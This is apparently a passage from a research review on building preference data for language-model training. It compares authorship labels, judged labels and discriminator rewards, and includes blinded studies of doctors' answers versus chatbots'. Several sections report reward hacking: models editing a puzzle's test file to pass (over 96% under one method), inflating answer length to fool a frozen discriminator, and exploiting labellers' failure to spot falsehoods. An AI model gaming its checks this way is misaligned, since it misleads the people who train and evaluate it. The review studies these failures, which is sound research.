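A judge who guesses at random has a = 0.5, and the pick wins half the time, as imitation alone would. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with the researchers in about 73% of comparisons. If a judge is right that often, the pick wins 58% of the time. A trainer can then teach the model to write more answers like the ones picked, and repeat the process.

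The formula assumes that the judge is equally reliable on every pair. In practice most mistakes fall on close pairs, where they matter less. The reward model for helpfulness in *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. An authorship label does not indicate how much better one answer is. The *Llama 2* team had annotators rate this, and also used the ratings in training to require a larger gap in reward where annotators saw a larger difference.

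Nakano and colleagues saw the same effect with a real model trained to imitate human demonstrators. Labellers 68% of the time preferred the best of 64 of the model's answers, as chosen by a reward model, to a single one. The researchers argue that they would not expect imitation alone to produce answers that are preferred to the demonstrators' more than half the time, though they allow that it might if the model made fewer random slips than the people it copied.

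A model can also get past the limit without anyone judging its training answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers written by two smaller models. They always marked the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, without using a judge. The trained model's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 57.5. The same starting model reached 63.0 when trained on pairs that came from much stronger models and had been judged by GPT-4o.

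Geng and colleagues explain this by the difference between the two answers. A model can learn from that difference how to improve, even if it already writes better answers than either one. In an artificial test, they took a model that used about six bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. After training, it used 81 headings per answer, compared with about one when they reversed the labels.

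So training on an authorship label can also make a model better than its examples, provided the preferred author's answers are the better ones. When Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer a weaker model's answers to its own, the model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 63.2. A strong model that learns to prefer worse human answers is in much the same position.

### What judging changes in a dataset

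One widely used dataset shows how many labels a judge may overturn. For each of 12,859 prompts, Intel's Orca DPO pairs contain an answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and one from a Llama 2 model, and the OpenAI model's answer is always marked as chosen. This is an authorship label that favours a machine. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling software company Argilla, describes what happened when the company's developers had GPT-4 Turbo rate both answers in every pair, in shuffled order.

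| Result of the new ratings | Pairs (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original label confirmed | 6,900 | 53% |
| Tie | 4,000 | 31% |
| Original label reversed | 2,000 | 16% |

With ties counted as half, the original label was right with probability 0.69. That is close to the figure of about 0.7 implied by Yang and colleagues' scores for SPIN, where the favoured answers also came from a chatbot. The judge here belonged to the same model family as the chatbots that wrote the favoured answers. If it preferred their style, it would have left some wrong labels unchanged. Its ordinary mistakes would also have reversed some correct labels.

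Argilla swapped the reversed pairs, then removed the ties, the pairs whose chosen answer scored below 8, and the prompts that also appeared in the training set of GSM8k, a mathematics test. This left 5,922 pairs. dvilasuero (2024), who announced the cleaned set on Hugging Face, reported that a model trained on it outperformed baselines despite using 54% fewer pairs. The improvement may have come from the corrected labels, the removal of weak answers, or both.

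In other cases a judge makes little difference. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs from the two small models, it agreed with the original labels 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, against 63.4 for labels based on model size alone. A judge may not be worth paying for if one author is reliably better than the other.

Wrong labels are only part of the problem, however. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any habit that distinguishes two authors also predicts the label if the same author always wins. Take some feature of style that should not affect the label, such as the use of bullet points. If it appears in a share p_c of the chosen author's answers and a share p_r of the rejected author's, then someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label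 with accuracy

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

The same arithmetic applies to people and models. Suppose 70% of human answers and 10% of the model's are under fifty words. Length alone predicts the authorship label correctly 80% of the time, and more data of the same kind will not lower that figure. A model trained on these labels can do well by learning to write short answers, even if the answers don't get better. If judges instead chose the human answer in half of the pairs, for reasons unrelated to length, short answers would be chosen as often as rejected, so length would not predict the judges' choices.

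Curci and colleagues tested this with answers written by models. They trained a small open model on a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a judge, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. They then regenerated the answers with just two models at a time, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred, and the average fell by 0.14 points across the pairs they tried. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success with a single pair, perhaps because the two teams trained different models.

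The comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect either, because the judged dataset also had more authors. For most of the models tested, Curci and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding authors without a judge, so the variety of authors accounts for at least some of the gap.

### Helping judges with what they miss

The obvious objection is that judges have limits too. Nakano and colleagues found that labellers struggled to spot subtle false statements, which makes reward hacking possible. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard against an early reward model, its scores kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less and less. The problem could get worse as models improve, because a reader who can recognise a better summary of a Reddit post may not recognise a better proof.

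One reply is to help the judges. Nakano and colleagues required the model to support its answers with quotes from web pages, because checking whether a source supports a claim is much easier than establishing from scratch whether the claim is true. They also warned that this training rewards a model for picking sources that labellers find convincing, even when those sources give a one-sided account of the evidence.

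In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters what help annotators have. They had the same annotators check preference pairs under three conditions, trained a reward model on each set of results, and averaged each model's scores on a group of benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting point) | 71.0 |
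| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a strict protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided reading could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large to be. Replacing authorship labels with judged ones may therefore add very little if annotators only read the two answers quickly.

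The other reply is that some tasks hardly need a judge. A program can test code or check the result of a mathematics problem, whoever wrote the solution. Developers now use such checks extensively to train reasoning models. Liu and colleagues note that simple rules cannot capture more complex preferences, and much of what people ask an assistant involves such preferences. A program could check that an answer about bread mentions starch, but not whether the remark about toasting is worth the extra sentence.

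### How developers build preference data now

Most recent methods combine a little careful human judging with a lot of judging by models. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People checked a small share of them under the strict protocol. Language models then labelled more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. A reward model trained on the results helped to find pairs like those it still got wrong, and these went back for more labelling. Finally, reward models and language models sorted the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

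The team kept 26 million pairs. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs had not improved the reward model, whereas adding checked pairs improved it steadily. When Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, the average score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, evidently because many of the original labels had been the wrong way round.

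Developers still use authorship labels, but now often apply them to two models of very different strength. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports using pairs in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. With a gap that wide, q is probably high. The developers also added pairs judged by a GPT model. They made sure the judge always saw some answers from weaker models, and they used the worst answer as the rejected one. They also had to control for length, because larger models write longer answers, so the unjudged pairs favoured long ones.

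Companies can also ask users to judge the answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT does when it sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that many will click without reading. They propose taking the two responses from models of different strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time, a user who picks it about half the time over many comparisons is probably choosing at random, and the developer can discard that user's choices.

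The method uses authorship to check the judge, and still counts an attentive user's vote for the weaker model. But it assumes that users ask broadly similar questions, so a careful reader whose questions suit the weaker model unusually well could look careless.

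## The case for human writing as one signal among several

Cai and Li keep authorship in the training process only to check the judge. Supporters of the third view give human writing a larger role. They accept that a model may write the better answer to any given prompt, but argue that human text is still useful because a large body of it has qualities that a single score does not measure.

If a thousand people each write a story about a lighthouse, the stories will differ in plot, tone and length. A model trained to win comparisons might find one kind of story that judges like and write it a thousand times. Each copy could win its comparison, and a judge who sees only two stories at a time would never notice the repetition. A model tested only on its final result can also lose restraint and attention to intent, since the test encourages neither. A programmer who fixes a bug, by contrast,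 usually changes a line or two, and someone doing a puzzle usually knows that altering the answer key doesn't count as solving it.

### How human writing becomes a reward

The usual tool is a discriminator, whose score serves as the reward. The idea comes from research on simulated physical control tasks. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) aimed to have a program learn from recordings of an expert, without any reward and without asking the expert for more. Copying the expert's actions requires many recordings, because small mistakes lead the program into situations the expert never faced, where it makes larger ones. Inverse reinforcement learning instead finds a cost function under which the expert does better than anyone else, then trains the program to minimize it. This avoids the build-up of mistakes but is very slow.

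Ho and Ermon proved that, with no restriction on the cost function, this whole procedure produces a program that encounters the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the expert does. So they trained the program to match those frequencies directly. They adapted the method from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In their version, training repeatedly alternates between teaching a discriminator to tell the program's behaviour from the expert's and rewarding the program for behaviour that looks like the expert's.

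For a language model, the expert's behaviour is the set of demonstrations. If π_data is their distribution and π is the policy's, the best possible discriminator gives a response y the score

$$D(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

This is the probability that y is a demonstration, if half of the texts are demonstrations. Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's are ominous, and the discriminator can detect only this difference. An ominous story scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and any other story scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. The model gets a higher reward by writing fewer ominous stories, until 10% of its stories are ominous and both kinds score 0.5. The reward for a story therefore depends on how often the model writes similar ones, which a judge who sees only two texts can't take into account.

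The method also keeps some of the label's weaknesses. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert is best, and the goal is still to match the demonstrators. A discriminator can rank a poor answer above an excellent one if the poor one is more typical of people.

### Multiplying correctness by human-likeness

Damani and colleagues deal with this by leaving correctness to a separate check. Their method, VARL, trains a policy and a discriminator together, with the reward

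$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\cdot D\big(\phi(y),x\big)$$

Here c is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails. The function φ selects the discriminator's input, which might be the finished code without the model's reasoning. A response that fails gets a reward of 0, however human it looks, and one that passes gets a reward between 0 and 1. The discriminator therefore trains only on responses that pass, so none of its training goes toward learning that people make fewer obvious mistakes.

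Adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them would reward cheating. Suppose a model can pass a flawed check by cheating, and the discriminator gives the cheating response a score of 0.02. The sum is 1.02, which is more than an honest failed attempt could earn, while the product is only 0.02.

Multiplication puts correctness first for any single answer, but not always for the model as a whole. The average reward is the share of answers that pass, multiplied by the average discriminator score of those answers. A model that is right half the time, with an average score of 0.5, has an average reward of 0.25, while one that is right 90% of the time, with an average score of 0.2, has an average reward of 0.18. Training would favour the less accurate model, which is a problem if the better solutions are ones that people seldom write.

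### Bug fixes, stories and a flawed checker

Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on fixing bugs in Python programs. The demonstrations were 22,000 fixes that people had written for programming-competition problems, and a fix counted as correct if the program then passed its tests. VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 65%, and the model's edits stayed about as small as the human ones. Training with the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs despite an instruction in its prompt not to.

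A model trained only on the discriminator's score for human-likeness learned to make small edits but did not become more accurate, and the same was true of a model trained by SFT. People and discriminators can detect how much of a program a fix changes, but neither can easily detect whether the fix works. A trainer who wants small edits could also penalise large ones directly, so the discriminator is more useful for habits that nobody has thought to list.

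In the second experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters learned from 25,000 highly rated stories on Reddit. No program can check a story, so a Gemini model compared each new story with a human one in place of the tests. With GPT-5.5 as the final judge, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the Gemini judge alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of that model's stories were ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones. About 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other models. VARL's stories were much closer to the human mix.

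Even the better models lost most comparisons, so q was nearly 0.8 for these writers, this small model and this judge. People did not judge the stories, and readers might prefer the ominous ones. But a reader who asks for several stories would presumably notice the pattern.

The third experiment used a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the model combines three or four integers to reach a target. The model also had to return the file that tests its solution, and could cheat by editing that file. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with reward hacking in about 1% of cases. When Damani and colleagues instead used SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the flawed test, the hacking rate stayed above 96%. Adding a penalty for drifting from the SFT model didn't help, probably because the penalty works token by token and a cheating answer can reuse most of the usual tokens.

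OpenAI's o4-mini model, not a person, wrote the demonstrations for this puzzle, and a tenth of them cheated. The discriminator could still discourage cheating because the policy came to cheat much more often than the demonstrations did. If the policy cheated 96% of the time, the best discriminator would score cheating at about 0.09 and honest solutions at about 0.96. By the same formula, training should settle at a hacking rate near 10%, not the observed 1%. The gap may arise because Damani and colleagues train the discriminator partly on stored older answers, which include an early burst of cheating. Either way, the experiment shows that mostly honest examples can be useful even when a model wrote them.

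The choice of φ, which determines what the discriminator sees, also matters. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the model's responses swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues got steadier training by showing the discriminator short Gemini-written descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. So the trainer still has to decide which features of human writing are worth copying.

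### Learning from demonstrations without a checker

Many tasks have no test to combine with the discriminator's score. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) introduces RARO, which trains a policy and a critic on expert demonstrations alone. The critic sees an expert's answer alongside the policy's and learns to identify the expert's. On a version of Countdown, RARO nearly matched training with a true checker, and it beat the other checker-free methods in mathematics and poetry. In the bug-fixing result, by contrast, the discriminator alone did not improve accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that RARO's critic reasons before it decides, so it can sometimes work out that an answer is wrong.

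The best test with real human text used meeting transcripts. In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to continue transcripts of real meetings. A discriminator learned to rank what people had actually said above the model's continuations, and its score was the reward. Human evaluators compared 50 continuations for each pair of systems. They found GLARE's more useful than an SFT model's 62% of the time and more human-like 69% of the time. GLARE also did better than SPIN.

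The evaluators preferred GLARE's continuation to the real one in 28% of comparisons for usefulness and 17% for human-likeness. If the usefulness judgments measure quality, q was 0.72. But the evaluators had read a summary of the real meeting and had been told to look for consistency with it, which favours the human text. The task is also more like simulating users than doing an assistant's work, since a continuation in which everyone spoke like an expert adviser would be a poor forecast of a council meeting.

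### A method for imitating humans that learned from chatbots

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) present PARED, another method that needs no checker, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Despite the title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered each prompt once as if for an adult and once as if for a child.

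PARED's discriminator takes eight numbers as input for each answer, rather than the text. Two are another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five are the shares of different topics, and one is the length. The discriminator learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of the demonstrations. For the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the demonstrations therefore determine only how much weight those two scores get.

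The discriminator probably learned partly to recognize who wrote an answer. It ranked a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random answer from a different model about 87% of the time. When both answers came from GPT-5.1 and only one was written with the special instructions for adults or children, it ranked that one higher only 68% of the time.

Wiliński and colleagues also ran DPO, always using the demonstration as the chosen response and a saved answer from the small Qwen model as the rejected one. The table shows how often a Gemini judge preferred each trained model to the original Qwen model, excluding ties.

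| Training on the same 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| DPO alone | 46.9% |
| SFT alone | 79.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the two judge scores | 73.8% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |

The 46.9% probably reflects a fault in the training rather than in the labels. SFT on the same demonstrations produced a much better model, at least according to the judge, so the chosen answers must mostly have been good. The DPO run was short and used a learning rate about 600 times smaller than SFT's, so the model may hardly have changed. In 344 of 800 comparisons, the judge gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, which would fit two models that write much alike. DPO's loss can also fall without the chosen answers becoming more likely, as happened with SPIN.

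The 82.0% doesn't show that the labels worked, either. SFT alone had already reached 79.0%, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so DPO may have added nothing. Huang and colleagues also couldn't get DPO to train reliably on meetings. The success or failure of one training run depends on too many other factors to show whether the labels were right.

The comparison between imitation and training on judge scores was also inconclusive. After SFT, PARED beat training on the judge scores by 12 points with Qwen. With a small Gemma model, PARED reached 61.8%, while training on the judge scores reached 75.9%. SFT on the demonstrations hardly helped Gemma, which scored 50.1%, so it may have had less to learn from them.

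A model can learn to exploit a discriminator, as it can any other reward model. Demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, and the first discriminator had learned that longer answers were more typical of demonstrations. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating it, the model's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, and the discriminator eventually scored them above the demonstrations over 90% of the time. The win rate after SFT was only 58.1%. With regular updates, the answers stayed near 650 tokens. Removing length from the eight numbers worked about as well, with or without updates.

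### How alike are the answers of models?

The argument from variety depends on whether models' writing is less varied than people's. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar each pair was. The score is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

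For 79% of the requests, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of one company's model gave the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. A developer therefore can't easily avoid the sameness by collecting answers from several models.

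Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. Scores from reward models and model judges matched the average human rating less closely when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. If a judge scores one answer well above another when people consider both good, a model trained on those scores will learn to stop giving the lower-scored one.

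Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the similarity scores lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than the first comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale.

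Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the metaphors were repetitive. The river appeared in 80.5% of their own 750 answers, compared with 90.2% of the original ones. But they point out that nobody had asked people the same question, and argue that people might choose the river just as often because the comparison is ancient.

Other researchers have since compared models with people, and they mostly find that people vary more:

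- In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.657 for answers from different people to the same prompts. Pairs of models were also more alike than pairs of people in 12 of 13 languages, the exception being Basque.
- *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports that different models' answers to standard creativity tests varied far less than different people's.
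- In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), three models wrote metaphors while playing people with the same backgrounds as the human writers. Every set of model metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the set from people who had used AI for ideas.

Comparing a single model with many people is a little unfair. As *NoveltyBench* (2025) points out, one person asked repeatedly for the best car to buy will probably keep naming the same one, and variety appears only across a population. Comparisons between different models avoid this problem. Still, one model may answer millions of people who would otherwise have asked many different friends, so its repetition matters too.

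Variety also takes more than one form. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared texts from four GPT models with texts from 240 people and found that the models used a more varied vocabulary. A model can use a wider range of words than most people do and still make the same point every time.

Much of the sameness seems to arise in post-training. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models that have only been pre-trained continue Reddit conversations in substantially more varied ways than models trained to follow instructions. Better prompts can recover some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of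 distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

An authorship label does help preserve variety, since a method such as SPIN pulls the model towards the whole range of its demonstrators. But it does so by marking the model's answers as worse even when they are better than the human ones. Combining a discriminator with a check can encourage the same range among good answers only. How much variety matters depends on the request. Most people who ask about bread would be happy to get the same correct answer as everyone else, but readers of fiction would not want every story to be ominous.

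### Training on recycled output

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble one another partly because they learn from one another's text. The smaller models trained on ChatGPT's UltraChat dialogues are an example. If this continues for many generations, each model might lose a little of the variety left in the previous one, a decline researchers call *model collapse*.

A simple calculation shows how it could happen. Let V be the probability that two random answers are of different kinds, and suppose each new model learns from n answers by the previous one and reproduces their proportions exactly. Rare kinds sometimes fail to appear among the n answers, and then they are gone for good. After t generations, the expected variety is

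$$V_t = V_0\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With n = 100, half the variety disappears in 69 generations. If the developers instead keep the original 100 human answers and all later ones, they can add 100 new answers each generation and train on the whole collection. Each new batch is then a smaller share of the total, so the losses shrink quickly, and the expected total loss never exceeds 1%.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, uses experiments on real models to challenge the more alarming forecasts about synthetic data. The models deteriorated when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it accumulated alongside the original data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, is less optimistic. It argues that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

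The calculation leaves out two things that have opposite effects. First, a model that favours the most common answer, as with the river, would lose variety much faster than chance alone predicts, since chance losses would be tiny with millions of answers per generation. Second, developers don't have to train on everything a model writes. They can discard wrong or repetitive answers, and a checked proof is useful training data even if a model wrote it.

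If the worry is right, it is a good reason to keep collecting human text and to record where it came from. But it doesn't justify marking a particular human answer as better than a model's, because the original answers protect variety just by staying in the collection.

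## Blind comparisons of practical answers and professional work

Whether a trainer should mark a particular human answer as better depends on q, the probability that it is better. Blinded comparisons estimate q, but only for the writers, model and judges involved. A doctor may write much worse when replying to strangers in spare time than at work, and the chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026.

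### Doctors' replies on Reddit

An early comparison by Ayers and colleagues (2023) used patients' questions from a public Reddit forum where doctors answer. Evaluators rated ChatGPT's replies as better and more empathic than the doctors'. A large sample of online participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* agreed, and they also liked and trusted the chatbot's replies more. Such readers can tell whether a reply sounds kind, but many would miss an error such as a wrong dose.

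In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to judge instead. In the spring of 2025 they surveyed 52 physicians, about half of them in North America. The human answers came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum whose moderators check doctors' credentials. The researchers began with 300 recent, highly rated replies, narrowed them to 86 that were clear and of general interest, and drew 20 at random. They then pasted each patient's question, unedited, into GPT-4 and Meta AI. Each physician saw three questions and ranked the three answers to each, which were shown in random order without names.

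The physicians preferred GPT-4's answer to the doctor's in 118 of 150 comparisons. A ranking allows no ties, so q was 32/150, or 0.21. For Meta AI, q can be calculated from the average ranks. The doctors' answers had an average rank of 2.53, so an average of 1.53 of the two AI answers ranked above the doctor's. GPT-4 accounts for 0.79 of that, which leaves 0.74 for Meta AI and gives a q of 0.26.

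The nine physicians with more than 15 years in practice also favoured the AI answers. However, few of the judges are likely to have been specialists in the subjects of the questions they saw. Surgeons were the largest group, and more than half of the 52 judges had practised for less than five years.

Doctors on Reddit are unpaid and answer people they have never examined, so a model can outperform them without writing as well as a careful doctor. Some evidence suggests that their replies are poor even by absolute standards. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies to health questions on Reddit in ten areas, including empathy and the recognition of uncertainty. Replies from accounts tagged as physicians' received at least 45% negative ratings in nine of the ten areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies received more than 90% positive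 ratings in nine of the ten.

How much this weak baseline matters depends on where the trainer gets human answers. If they come from a forum like this one, the forum's q of 0.21 is the right figure, and a label that favours the doctor would be wrong about four times in five. A trainer who pays doctors to write demonstrations should expect a higher q, and needs evidence from doctors who were trying to write a good answer.

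### Doctors with time to write

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria for marking the replies. GPT-4.1 marks the replies, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

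Doctors also wrote replies, some from scratch and some by editing a model's. In the comparison with models from September 2024, the replies doctors wrote alone scored lowest, but doctors could improve a model's reply by editing it. By April 2025, unedited replies from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors. For the older models, the best replies were written jointly by a model and a person, so they can't sensibly be labeled as the work of one or the other.

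OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. The marking scheme may also favour models, since a long reply has more chances to satisfy ten criteria than a short one. A good average can also hide serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) points out that the models' HealthBench scores drop by a third in the worst case, and that the models remain unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. If doctors are more reliable in emergencies, q could be high for those prompts and low for the rest.

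A harder version followed in 2026. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gave doctors unlimited time and access to the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists these scores:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
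| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The doctors were level with one leading model and well ahead of another. They might have done worse on ordinary questions, because about a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. The result also depends on the model's tools. The two versions of GPT-5.4 scored 11 points apart, and ChatGPT for Clinicians can search the medical literature. A trainer comparing doctors with a bare model would therefore get a different answer from one comparing them with the full product.

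OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that comes closer than a checklist score to a preference between two answers. Doctors wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and the internet but without AI, and a separate panel of doctors compared them with replies from several models. The panel reviewed 3,500 replies and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, above the doctors' on every criterion. The doctors' replies more often missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary information. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, gives no scores, and doesn't say whether the panel knew who had written each reply.

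### Two blinded tests with specialists

Independent researchers have since published a much more detailed comparison, *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026). They built 12 cases from real sensor data and fictional patient histories. Each case had 12 questions of the kind that people with diabetes might ask about readings from a sensor that records their blood sugar around the clock. Six senior diabetes specialists from British hospitals, all with at least ten years' experience, each answered the questions for two cases. GPT-5.1 answered the questions for all 12, with the help of a program that looked up relevant passages in clinical guidelines.

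The same six specialists then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without seeing the authors' names. Three specialists rated each answer, and none rated their own. The model's answers averaged 4.37 and the specialists' 3.58. The model's lead was largest for empathy (1.06 points) and for giving the patient something to act on (0.99), and smaller for clinical accuracy (0.56) and adherence to guidelines (0.50).

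Guo and colleagues report no win rate, but one of their statistical tests sets a limit on it. The test ranks the 144 pairs of answers from the smallest difference in score to the largest, then adds up the ranks of the pairs in which the specialist scored higher. The total was 479. At most 30 pairs can have contributed to it, because even the 31 lowest ranks add up to 496. So the specialist's answer scored higher in at most 21% of pairs, and q was at most about 0.2 unless many pairs tied exactly.

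That is as low as the figure for Reddit, although these writers were specialists answering in their own field. But they may not have put in much effort. The researchers suggested 150 to 250 words per answer and set no time limit, yet the specialists averaged 73 words, while the model averaged 211. Guo and colleagues found no sign that length explained the difference in scores. The model also scored higher than each of the six specialists, including one whose answers averaged 191 words. Still, short answers can be a sign of haste, and a statistical correction for length can't show what the specialists would have written with more care.

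The medical content is harder to assess than the tone. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was only 0.09 for clinical accuracy, compared with 0.32 for empathy. They flagged both sides' answers as unsafe about equally often, but 20 of the 23 comments explaining a flag were about the model's answers. Most of those concerned a type of diabetes drug that the British health service provides only to patients above a certain body mass index. Specialists who regularly prescribe under those rules are likely to know them, while a model with general guidelines may not account for them.

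The raters could also often tell who had written an answer. Removing the names does little to hide which answer a doctor wrote when one is a 40-word note and the other is a polished 200-word explanation. Guo and colleagues asked the raters to guess the author, and they were right in 697 of 864 ratings (81%). One rater did no better than chance among the definite guesses, while the other five were right at least 82% of the time.

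*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) reports a similar preference in other areas of medicine. Sixteen physicians from six specialties rated answers to 85 cases without knowing who had written them. The main system, Healink, uses several AI agents to guide patients after they leave hospital. The physicians rated every AI system's answers above those of their fellow doctors for both accuracy and completeness. Completeness made up half of the marking, so brief answers were at a disadvantage here too.

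*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, by contrast, found that physicians outperformed ChatGPT at advising on drug treatment in real cases. Answer lengths were similar to those in the diabetes study, with a median of 77 words for the physicians and 186 for the chatbot. The evaluators, who ranged from beginners to experts, recognised the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time. So judges may still prefer the doctor's answers when they can recognise the chatbot's and those are more than twice as long. Advice on medicines often depends on getting one interaction or one dose right, and extra explanation can't make up for a mistake there.

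### Compassion and counselling

Guo's specialists trailed furthest on empathy, which researchers have also tested separately. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 participants read descriptions of good and bad personal experiences, then compared an AI's reply with a person's. Participants preferred the AI's reply and rated it as more compassionate, even when the human writers were experts who respond to people in crisis, and even when the researchers told every participant who had written each reply.

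Part of the explanation is that the AI's replies gave a stronger impression of understanding and caring about the writer. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* coded the replies from the medical forum and found that the chatbot validated feelings more, praised people for seeking help, and sounded less hurried than the doctors. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* reports that chatbots also used more reassuring and affirming language than therapists did. One therapist thought ChatGPT's opening lines sounded very much like what a therapist would say.

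A model can include such sentences in every reply, while a tired or busy person may leave them out. Whether they improve a reply depends on what the recipient needs. A caller to a crisis line may need to feel heard first. Someone who keeps asking for reassurance about the same worry may need a counsellor to gently decline to give it, and an onlooker could easily rate that reply as cold.

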